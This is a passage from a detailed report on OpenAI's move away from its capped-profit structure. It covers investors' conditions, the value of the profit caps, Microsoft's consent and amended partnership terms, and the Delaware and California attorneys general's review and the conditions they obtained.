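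- The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, cited documents seen by the New York Times and wrote that the money would convert to debt.
- ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* relayed a source's claim that some investors could renegotiate or take their money back.
- Transformer wrote that OpenAI would have to repay the full $6.6 billion plus 9% interest.

These accounts are compatible, because a note that never converts into shares is still a loan. Its holder can ask for repayment or accept shares on better terms. An investor who put in $100 million would get about 0.064% of the company at a valuation of $157 billion. At a renegotiated valuation of $100 billion, the same money would buy 0.1%, and everyone else's share would shrink. If the investor insisted on repayment and the 9% was an annual rate, OpenAI would owe about $118 million after two years,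 or about $7.8 billion for the whole round.

It is less clear what OpenAI had to change. The Peak described the condition as becoming a for-profit enterprise, but the business that took the money was already a for-profit company under a nonprofit. The condition could have meant removing the profit cap, ending the nonprofit's control, or both. Taylor later testified that the restructuring was a condition of both Thrive's and SoftBank's investments, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. His testimony supports the press reports of a condition but does not establish whether the nonprofit could have kept control under the original terms.

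OpenAI had considerable bargaining power in this round. Reuters described strong investor demand, and OpenAI asked the investors it accepted not to invest in rival startups. A company desperate for money would have struggled to make that request.

### The SoftBank-led round of March 2025

The second deal is better documented because SoftBank published its main terms in *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). The company said it had agreed on March 31 to invest up to $40 billion at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money, or $300 billion including all of it. It would pay in two installments, and the size of the second depended on the restructuring.

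| Installment | If OpenAI restructured in time | If it missed the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| December 2025 | Up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | Up to $40 billion | $20 billion |

The deadline for restructuring was the end of 2025, or early 2026 in certain circumstances. Half the round, $20 billion, was at risk if OpenAI missed it. Some press reports gave a smaller figure because SoftBank planned to pass on up to $10 billion to other investors. NBC DFW, for example, reported that SoftBank could reduce its own portion from $30 billion to $20 billion.

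SoftBank required OpenAI to complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". A waterfall is the order in which a company pays its investors and how much each receives, so the condition covered the profit caps. SoftBank's announcement did not list an end to the nonprofit's control as a condition. The announcement only summarizes the contract, but SoftBank's later behavior suggests that ending the nonprofit's control was not essential to it.

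OpenAI was still planning to make the business independent of the nonprofit when the round closed, according to Fortune (2025). It dropped that part of the plan in May. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, responded that "nothing has really changed" and that the new plan was "something that we expected", NBC DFW reported. He repeated that OpenAI had to finish by the end of the year. Altman said that SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025).

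SoftBank's money would convert into preferred shares of the restructured company. In a sale or liquidation, SoftBank would get its original investment back before common shareholders received anything. If OpenAI went public, the preferred shares would become common stock. SoftBank therefore wanted a company whose shares it could eventually sell on a stock exchange.

In October 2025 SoftBank's board approved the last $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring (Muppidi, *SoftBank Greenlights Remaining $22.5 Billion of OpenAI Investment*). OpenAI completed it on October 28, and SoftBank paid on December 26 (SoftBank, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). Together with the $7.5 billion paid in April, this completed the $30 billion investment SoftBank had intended to keep for itself and brought its stake in OpenAI to about 11%.

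### What the cap was worth to an investor

Suppose an investor puts in an amount *I* when the company is worth *V*₀, and so owns a share of *I*/*V*₀. If the company is later worth *V*, ordinary shares are worth *I* × *V*/*V*₀. A cap of *m* times the investment limits the investor to *m* × *I*. The two amounts are equal when *V* = *m* × *V*₀, so the cap starts to limit the investor's return when the company reaches *m* times its value when the investor bought in, whatever the amount invested.

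OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. The October 2024 round valued the company at $157 billion. If investors in that round had a cap of 10 times, for example, it would start to limit their returns at a valuation of $1.57 trillion.

| Later value of OpenAI | Payoff from ordinary shares | Payoff with a cap of 10 times | Excess that goes to the nonprofit |
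|---|---|---|---|
| $157 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $318 million | $318 million | Nothing |
| $1.57 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 trillion | $3.18 billion | $1 billion | $2.18 billion |
| $15.7 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The example assumes that the company eventually pays out its full value and that later rounds do not dilute the investor's share. If dilution cut the share in half, the cap would not limit the investor's return until the company was worth $3.14 trillion. At $852 billion, the valuation JBizNews gave in May 2026, the investor would have $543 million with or without the cap.

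A cap of 100 times would not affect the 2024 investor until OpenAI was worth $15.7 trillion, or an investor who joined SoftBank's round at a $300 billion valuation until OpenAI was worth $30 trillion. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago who opposed the restructuring, argued on these grounds that the cap "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds", as Obsolete quoted him. His argument assumed a cap of 100 times, and it would be weaker if new investors faced a much lower one, as OpenAI had said it expected.

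The earliest investors had more to gain from removing the cap. An investor who bought in at a hypothetical $2 billion valuation would reach the cap of 100 times the investment when OpenAI was worth $200 billion, or $400 billion if their stake had been diluted by half. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. After five increases the cap would be about 249 times the investment, so these investors would reach it later but their returns would still be limited. Reuters noted that early investors would gain even more if the cap ended.

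Obsolete argued that because the profit caps matter only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, investors who fight to remove them must see a real chance of that. Altman said the caps made sense when it looked as though one AGI company might dominate, but not in a world with many such companies. If he was right, the caps were unlikely to cost investors much.

A small chance of a huge return can still make up much of an investment's value. Suppose there is a 60% chance that OpenAI becomes worthless, a 35% chance that it doubles in value and a 5% chance that it becomes worth 30 times as much. These numbers are purely illustrative. On average, $100 million in ordinary shares would return $220 million:

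0.35 × $200 million + 0.05 × $3 billion = $220 million

A cap of 10 times would change only the last outcome, but it would reduce the average return to $120 million:

0.35 × $200 million + 0.05 × $1 billion = $120 million

An investor could therefore think that OpenAI would probably never reach the cap and still pay far more for uncapped shares. Likewise, the nonprofit's right to everything above the cap could be valuable even if OpenAI would probably never reach it. Obsolete used estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to describe a scenario in which AGI made OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion, most of which would have gone to the nonprofit under the old rules.

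Investors may also have disliked the caps because capped claims with different multiples are hard to value and sell, especially on a stock exchange. OpenAI's lawyers emphasized this problem when they asked for equity that was easier to understand. It would have mattered even to an investor who expected only a modest return.

### What abandoning the plan would have cost

If OpenAI had given up on the restructuring in late 2025, it would first have lost the $20 billion it had not yet received from SoftBank and its partners. By October 2026 it might also have had to repay or renegotiate the $6.6 billion it raised in 2024. Investors could not demand the return of the $20 billion they had never paid, so Obsolete overstated the immediate danger when it added the two sums and described $26.6 billion that OpenAI might have to pay back.

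PYMNTS, a financial news site, put the conditional funding at roughly $19 billion, slightly less than SoftBank's announcement implies for its round alone. It wrote that without the restructuring, some of this money would turn into debt and OpenAI could lose some of it. Either outcome would have hurt OpenAI's plans to build data centers and design its own chips, and made later fundraising harder. Abandoning the restructuring would also have set back an eventual public offering.

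Losing the $20 billion at risk would have been serious for OpenAI, which was spending much more than it earned. Obsolete reported that the company expected to burn through $115 billion by the end of 2029. The $20 billion was about 17% of that.

But OpenAI could probably have survived under the old structure by growing more slowly and giving new investors a larger share. The contracts did not require it to close if it didn't restructure. It would still have had $20 billion from the SoftBank-led round, and the October 2024 investors could have agreed to a lower valuation instead of asking for their money back. SoftBank would have had reason to negotiate because it had already put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and a funding crisis would have reduced the value of its stake. OpenAI might still have fallen behind competitors that could pay for AI out of their other businesses.

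### Whether investors forced the change

The conditions were coercive if OpenAI's board would otherwise have kept the old structure. If its leaders wanted to restructure anyway, the deadlines look more like a commitment they chose to make. There is good evidence that management, at least, wanted the change.

On September 13, 2024, before the first of the two rounds closed, Hays reported in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change* (2024) that Altman had told employees to expect the change the following year. Reuters reported that OpenAI was already talking to lawyers about becoming a benefit corporation. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in May 2025 that the board had been considering a reorganization for the past year, which would mean it started several months before investors set the first deadline. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and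 AI Spending Spree* (2025) also reported that OpenAI initiated the conversion, hoping to appeal to investors.

OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to welcome the plan as well. Their profit participation units had caps, and ordinary shares would not.

The 2024 investors had given OpenAI until about October 2026 to restructure, but management then accepted a deadline of the end of 2025 in its agreement with SoftBank, which also put three times as much money at risk. OpenAI signed the agreement before it had the consent of Microsoft or the two attorneys general, any of whom could have stopped the restructuring. If management had doubted the plan, it would have had good reason to ask for more time.

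The deadline also helped OpenAI make its case to others. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the investments it had secured were "conditioned on near-term structure changes." If the attorney general objected or took too long, he could be blamed for costing the company billions of dollars. Obsolete argued that aggressive deadlines reinforced OpenAI's claim that it could not keep growing without the restructuring, although that claim was far from certain.

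The claim is difficult to test. Obsolete initially said that the lawyers' statement about investors who declined contradicted earlier reports that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors had offered more than OpenAI wanted to take. It later accepted that "contradicted" was too strong, since some investors can refuse a deal that others are eager to join. More importantly, the eager investors had been offered a deal that penalized OpenAI for keeping the old structure, so their demand does not show how much they would have invested, or at what price, if the cap had been permanent.

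Investors had influence even though management was enthusiastic about the restructuring. OpenAI wanted ordinary shares largely because investors did, and its leaders could anticipate investors' demands before signing any contract. The conditions affected the nonprofit's board differently from management, because removing the cap required the board's approval and its directors had a duty to the mission even when this hurt fundraising. Once OpenAI had accepted the money, a director who came to doubt the plan would have had to justify losing $20 billion. The board controlled the company that signed the terms, and refusing them in the first place would have been much easier.

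Investors pressed harder to remove the cap on their profits than to end the nonprofit's control. In May 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to end that control and still received all of SoftBank's money. Obsolete took investors' calm response as a sign that the new plan differed little from the old one, because a PBC's directors would have to consider shareholders' interests even if the nonprofit appointed them. That is probably part of the explanation, but SoftBank's published condition concerned how OpenAI divided its profits, so OpenAI could also meet it while the nonprofit kept control.

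Whether the board could responsibly have refused the investors' terms depends on what the mission requires. OpenAI's lawyers quoted its charter, which says that to be effective the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities." On that reading, losing the money would have damaged the mission, so the directors' duty favored accepting the terms. Obsolete replied that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not that OpenAI builds it first. A board that took this view could have decided to raise less money and keep the cap. The lawyers did not tell the attorney general whether the directors had considered this.

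## Microsoft's consent to the restructuring and what it received for it

OpenAI had promised new investors that it would restructure by the end of 2025, but it needed Microsoft's permission. Although Microsoft still had no seat on the nonprofit's board, its first $1 billion investment in 2019 had come with an approval right. OpenAI spent most of a year negotiating for Microsoft's consent.

### The approval right over "Major Decisions"

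GeekWire found in an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 that certain "Major Decisions" needed the approval of the limited partners, meaning investors and staff. OpenAI could not merge with another company, dissolve itself, restructure or pay out money to its partners without that approval. Approval required a majority of the partners, weighted by how much money each had contributed.

Microsoft contributed about 85% of the total. If that was $1 billion, the other partners had contributed about $176 million. Together they would have had 15% of the vote, so they could neither approve a change without Microsoft nor block one it supported. In practice, this gave Microsoft a veto, but it could not restructure OpenAI by itself because the nonprofit ran the partnership.

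Microsoft's share of the capital contributed to OpenAI later grew. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, acknowledged at the Musk trial that the company had at one point contributed 98% of the capital, GeekWire reported. Venture firms that bought units in tender offers paid the sellers rather than OpenAI, so those purchases presumably did not count as contributions. That would explain how the firms could hold valuable claims and still have almost no say over OpenAI's structure.

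The memo's list does not include dismissing a chief executive, which helps explain why the right was of so little use to Microsoft in November 2023. The list does include mergers, so if the 2019 terms still applied, the directors would have needed Microsoft's consent to merge with Anthropic that weekend.

In a deposition, Wetter confirmed that the right covered the recapitalization of the business into a public benefit corporation. He also testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board. As a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, Microsoft had an interest in stressing its lack of votes. It had less to gain from admitting that the restructuring needed its approval, so that part of his testimony is more convincing.

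### From Project Watershed to the final agreement

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its plan to end the capped-profit structure, known internally as Project Watershed. Negotiations with Microsoft took up much of the following year and caused tension between the companies, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, possibly by asking federal regulators to examine the contract. Regulators were unlikely to finish such an inquiry by the end of the year, so a complaint would have been more useful as a threat than as a way around the veto.

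The hardest question was probably how many shares Microsoft should get for its capped claim on profit. Microsoft's adviser, Morgan Stanley, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, valued it at $353 billion.

Each estimate suited the bank's client. A capped claim does not grow in proportion to the company, so it makes up a larger share of the company when the valuation is lower. For example, a hypothetical $50 billion claim for Microsoft would be a third of a company worth $150 billion but only 14% of one worth $353 billion. A higher valuation would also have raised the claim's value somewhat, but not enough to close the gap.

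On September 11, 2025, the companies signed a memorandum of understanding that set Microsoft's stake at 32.5% and gave them 45 days to finalize the terms. The deal closed on October 28, two days after that period ended. By then, new investment had diluted the stake to about 27%. The transaction implied a valuation of $500 billion, far above either bank's estimate. At that price, each percentage point that went to Microsoft left $5 billion less for the nonprofit, the staff and the other investors.

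OpenAI was under more time pressure than Microsoft because half of the SoftBank-led round was at stake. But Microsoft also had good reasons to settle. A funding crisis would have hurt its investment in OpenAI, which was also one of its largest cloud customers, and a declaration of AGI could still have ended Microsoft's access to future models.

### What each side gained and gave up

The main terms, which OpenAI (2025) published on October 28, replaced much of the earlier contract.

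| Subject | Earlier terms | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial claim | A capped share of profit | About 27% of OpenAI Group, without a cap |
| Models and products | Rights that excluded AGI | Rights through 2032, including models developed after AGI |
| New cloud business | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | No such right, but OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services |
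| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with others |
| Decision that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it |

Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times the $13 billion it had committed. It also exceeded the $92 billion return that Microsoft had targeted in planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). A 27% stake is worth $92 billion when OpenAI is valued at about $341 billion. However, Microsoft would have to sell its shares to collect the $135 billion.

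Microsoft exchanged its temporary claim to 49% of OpenAI's profits for a smaller claim with no end date or cap, which is worth more if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable.

OpenAI would get computing for its $250 billion Azure commitment, and Microsoft would have to build and run the data centers, so the commitment was not simply a fee for Microsoft's consent. But it guaranteed Microsoft a great deal of business just as Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing orders before any competitor could. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon Web Services.

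OpenAI also gained several smaller freedoms. It could develop some products with other companies, keep its consumer hardware out of Microsoft's license, and release the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) It could also serve US national security customers on any cloud. Until AGI, Azure would remain the only cloud that could offer other customers OpenAI's API, the interface through which their software uses the models.

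Fortune reported that the agreement lifted a restriction, dating from the 2019 partnership, on OpenAI's ability to raise capital. The published terms give Microsoft no new approval right to replace the old one. If the full contract doesn't either, Microsoft traded its veto for the terms it received and can no longer block another restructuring in the same way.

It is hard to say how much Microsoft received specifically for its consent, because it already had a large claim on OpenAI's profits and any fair restructuring would have given it a large stake. Its veto probably mattered more to the size of that stake and to terms beyond the exchange of its profit claim for equity, such as the extension of its technology rights past AGI.

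### The decision that OpenAI has reached AGI

Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI, though Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models. The nonprofit was founded to keep AGI beneficial, and this clause let its directors withhold AGI from the company's largest investor.

The October agreement weakened this power in two ways. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but the declaration had no contractual effect until a panel of independent experts verified it. Even after a verified declaration, Microsoft would have rights to the new models through 2032 "with appropriate safety guardrails."

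Verification would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, although OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period than before. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, which otherwise ran through 2030. But the agreement defined research narrowly, as the confidential methods used to develop models. Microsoft would keep its rights to the models' architecture and weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning them, so it could go on using and adapting the models without knowing every detail of how OpenAI had made them.

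The panel was reasonable because any investor would want an independent check on a declaration of AGI. Such a declaration would have saved OpenAI money, and without the panel, OpenAI's own directors would have decided whether the company still had to share its technology and revenue. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would choose the experts.

Extending Microsoft's rights past AGI is harder to justify from the nonprofit's point of view. An independent panel could have prevented a self-serving declaration of AGI even if Microsoft's rights had still excluded AGI. With the extension, the nonprofit lost its ability to withhold the most powerful models from a commercial partner, at least until 2032. It also lost bargaining power, because the board could no longer threaten to cut Microsoft off.

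The old power may have been weaker in practice than it looked. The directors never used it, and Microsoft could have challenged a declaration in court. While OpenAI relied entirely on Microsoft's data centers, it would have needed them to run the models it was withholding from Microsoft. That dependence was easing by 2025, so the clause was becoming easier to use when the nonprofit gave it up.

### The amendment of April 2026

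The October terms lasted six months. In early 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity that runs on Amazon's AI chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that Microsoft thought OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon might violate the Azure contract, and that Altman and Nadella personally negotiated the changes to the October terms.

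OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced the amended terms on April 27. They are the most recent the companies have published:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. New products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.
- Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.
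- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The Decoder puts that share at 20% of what Microsoft earned by selling OpenAI's models through Azure.

The payments to Microsoft now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a declaration of AGI would not stop them. As recently as February 27, the companies had said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The programmer Willison (2026) compared the two announcements and concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

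He is right about the parts that mattered most, since the payments and the license to models and products no longer depend on AGI. The companies did not mention the expert panel or Microsoft's research rights in April, so the panel may still help decide when those rights end.

OpenAI gained more commercial freedom from the amendment than Microsoft did. Microsoft could have tried to enforce its contract but settled instead. By then it was a large shareholder with no cap on its returns, so it stood to benefit if OpenAI sold more through Amazon. It had also joined OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March, which valued the company at $852 billion, according to Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*.

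Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), citing TechCrunch's account of a regulatory filing, reported that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 25% by June 2026 and 24% by September. Microsoft did not explain the decline. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 24% stake is worth about $204 billion, well above the value of Microsoft's larger stake in October 2025.

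Microsoft's income from OpenAI as a customer and partner has grown even faster. Wetter testified that Microsoft had earned about $9.5 billion in direct revenue from the partnership through March 2025. It then received $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026 and $10 billion in the following quarter. Bishop (2026) noted in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that the $10 billion was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue that quarter, and more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices.

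Microsoft does not disclose how much of this comes from cloud services and how much from its share of OpenAI's revenue, and it has to pay for the data centers out of the same money. But the figures largely confirm Amy Hood's 2019 prediction that the cap would matter less to Microsoft than selling computing to OpenAI. They also mean Microsoft now depends on OpenAI for a substantial part of its sales, while OpenAI can buy its computing elsewhere.

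## How two state attorneys general changed the plan

OpenAI could complete the restructuring only if Microsoft consented and two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, did not oppose it. By the time the attorneys general agreed not to, in October 2025, OpenAI had given up its plan to end the nonprofit's control and had accepted written conditions on the new structure.

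### Why Delaware and California had a say

The nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors, and its beneficiaries, all of humanity, are too large a group to go to court. The law therefore makes a public officer responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI, Inc. is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

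California had authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that California Attorney General Bonta's office eventually signed with OpenAI cites a state law on the supervision of charities. This law makes the attorney general primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets and ensuring that charities follow their founding documents, even if they are incorporated in another state.

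The legal test was whether the restructuring served the nonprofit's purpose, and the board's approval did not prove that it did. *Not for Private Gain* cited Delaware case law to argue that a transaction is not binding if it clearly threatens a charity's purpose or assets, even if directors with no personal interest in it approved it.

The attorneys general supervise charities, not public benefit corporations. They could question how OpenAI developed its models only because a charity controlled the business. If the nonprofit had become an ordinary minority shareholder, they would have kept their authority over its grants but lost nearly all their authority over the company building AI. Only significant shareholders can enforce the stated purpose of a Delaware public benefit corporation, and Not for Private Gain (2025) found no reported case of any doing so since the state passed its law more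 than a decade earlier. Jennings and Bonta were therefore also deciding how much power their own offices would have over OpenAI.

### Three versions of the plan

OpenAI's plan changed twice in ten months.

| | December 2024 | May 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit becomes a minority shareholder | The nonprofit keeps control | The nonprofit keeps control under written conditions |
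| Mission and profit | Directors balance them | Directors balance them | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Profit caps | Not mentioned | Removed | Removed |
| The nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | "Large", with no figure given | 26%, or about $130 billion, and a right to more shares |

OpenAI announced the second version on May 5, 2025. According to Lawfare, the company said it had decided that the nonprofit should keep control "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice said more directly that the change came after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The two accounts agree, although Jennings had a political interest in taking credit and OpenAI had reason to flatter officials whose approval it still needed. Even so, OpenAI probably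 would not have reversed a central part of its plan if it had expected both officials to accept the original.

The attorneys general may not have been the only reason OpenAI changed its plan. In February 2025, after Musk tried to buy the nonprofit, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which can help fend off an unwanted takeover. Not for Private Gain drew attention to that report. Keeping the nonprofit in control also caused OpenAI little trouble with investors, since SoftBank's published condition concerned profit caps. The attorneys general probably made the change necessary, while Musk's bid and SoftBank's flexibility made it easier to accept.

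The May announcement did not define control, and press reports said OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the new company's directors. Not for Private Gain argued that the power to dismiss directors would not be enough, because a director appointed by the nonprofit would have the same legal duty to weigh shareholders' interests as one appointed by investors. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for favoring profit, the replacement would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The signatories therefore wanted the company's founding certificate to put the mission above every other interest.

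Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers gave Bonta more detail in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The nonprofit alone would appoint the directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The company would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell itself. These powers did not change the directors' duty to balance mission and profit. The October conditions later changed that duty, but only for safety and security decisions.

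### The outside campaign

Three groups of critics intervened in April 2025, while the December plan was still in place. On April 9, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Twelve former employees submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On April 17, a third group sent the Not for Private Gain letter to both attorneys general. More than 30 people signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees, according to Goldman (2025). Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* lists the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz as signatories.

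The letter's main argument was that "no amount of money" would advance the nonprofit's purpose more than control of a leading AI company. A charity that owns an office building can sell it at a fair price and spend the proceeds on the same cause. But the nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, which depends on decisions about how to develop it and when to release it. Selling control for billions of dollars and spending the money on health care would do some good, but the nonprofit would lose its say in those decisions. The signatories also quoted Brockman: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

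This argument is weaker if nonprofit control makes the company uncompetitive, because a nonprofit that controls a minor AI company has little influence over AGI. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar point when they warned that a few companies with no charitable mission could end up controlling AGI. But they were defending the May version, in which the nonprofit kept control, so their point supports giving investors ordinary shares more than it supports removing the nonprofit.

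The lawyers answered directly that nobody had to put a price on control, because the nonprofit was keeping it. They wrote that the restructuring was neither a sale nor a conversion, and that it was "just not true" that OpenAI planned to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. This was unfair to the coalition, whose petition responded to the December plan, under which the new company would "run and control" the business. The lawyers treated an accurate description of that plan as a misconception, and so avoided explaining how the plan would have served the mission. They made these arguments in a private letter, which became public only because Obsolete obtained it.

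The lawyers had better answers to some of the coalition's legal arguments:

- The coalition compared OpenAI to nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. The lawyers replied that the cases against those providers relied on a statute specific to health facilities.
- The coalition argued that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets. According to the lawyers, those assets were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the business, and nobody had diverted them.
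- The coalition questioned the nonprofit's tax exemption. The lawyers said that charities may work through profit-making subsidiaries, as the Mozilla Foundation does with the developer of the Firefox browser, and that Bonta's own office had called such tax questions a matter for the Internal Revenue Service.

The critics wanted different remedies. The coalition asked Bonta to stop the restructuring and have the nonprofit's assets properly valued and distributed to charities independent of OpenAI. Not for Private Gain called for the nonprofit to keep control. If control of OpenAI is worth more to the mission than any amount of money, giving away the nonprofit's wealth would not make up for losing that control. The coalition's remedy makes more sense if the nonprofit had already lost real control.

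In their brief, the former employees called OpenAI's structure a "fundamental safeguard" and "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". OpenAI quoted both phrases to show that its 2019 restructuring had served the mission. But the former employees were supporting a lawsuit meant to stop OpenAI from abandoning that structure, so their description counts against the December plan at least as much as it supports the 2019 restructuring.

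### What the nonprofit's stake was worth

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit controlled the business, held a capped stake it had received in 2019 in exchange for assets, and had the right to all profits above the caps. Under the December plan, it would have traded all of this for shares. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a January 2025 press report that the shares would be worth about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's latest valuation, $157 billion, or 9% of the $340 billion valuation it was reportedly seeking.

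In February, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, more than three times the reported figure. The coalition used his bid to argue for a proper valuation. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham by a competitor who stood to gain from OpenAI's downfall, and said it was irrelevant because control was not changing hands.

Musk was bidding for control of OpenAI, while the $30 billion was for shares without control. Buyers usually pay extra for control, which may explain part of the difference between the two figures. But the bid is poor evidence of an actual price. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, according to an Axios report cited by OpenAI, and a bidder who expects to be refused can name almost any figure. Still, the bid would have made it harder for the nonprofit's directors to defend giving up both control and the profits above the caps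 for $30 billion.

Once OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, the dispute was mainly about what the nonprofit should receive for its right to those profits. Some critics thought a larger stake would not solve the problem. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the attorneys general to reject a plan for a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI as a whole had clearly been operating as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

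The nonprofit eventually received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The stake was worth more than four times the figure reported in January, but much of the increase came from OpenAI's higher valuation. At a $500 billion valuation, even a 19% stake would have been worth $95 billion.

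Whether this exchange was fair depends on how much OpenAI will eventually be worth. Suppose the old caps had entitled investors and staff to the first $1 trillion of the company's value and the nonprofit to everything above it. The $1 trillion figure is hypothetical, and the example leaves out the nonprofit's small share of profits below the caps.

| Eventual value of OpenAI | Old right to profits above the caps | New 26% stake |
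|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion, before the warrant |

In this example, the nonprofit is better off with shares until OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion, and much worse off if the company becomes as valuable as its founders hoped. The warrant would take effect at about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. To make up the whole difference at that point, the warrant would have to raise the nonprofit's share from 26% to 80%.

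Comparing the nonprofit's old rights with its new stake and warrant requires the terms of the caps and the size of the warrant, neither of which OpenAI has disclosed. Not for Private Gain therefore said it would welcome the exchange if the stake and warrant together matched the expected value of the old rights, and would otherwise consider it a loss for the public. It also raised the concern that the warrant's 15-year limit would give the nonprofit a financial reason to favor speed when caution would be better for the public.

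The attorneys general could examine nonpublic information. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the transaction, and the bank's involvement is the best available evidence that the price was defensible. Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Neither office published a detailed valuation with its decision. Because a range of prices can be fair, these reviews do not show that the nonprofit got the best terms it could have.

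### How the attorneys general obtained their conditions

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports that a change was coming and more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half and had negotiated extensively with OpenAI (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

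Neither attorney general sued OpenAI over the plan, but their ability to object to it let them bargain. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won might have lasted past its investors' deadline at the end of 2025, which gave the company a strong reason to make concessions.

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13. It signed the memorandum with Bonta's office on October 27. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, when the restructuring took effect. By Not for Private Gain's count, OpenAI made 20 concessions. They covered:

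- the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors, and its right to approve major changes such as a sale of the company;
- the mission, which OpenAI Group must share with the nonprofit, and the charter, whose principles it must follow;
- safety and security, including the role of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and measures to reduce risks to teenagers;
- the nonprofit's access to the company's research, models and staff;
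- the independence of directors, their training, and the number who may serve on both boards;
- annual public reports, regular meetings with the attorneys general and advance notice of changes to the structure.

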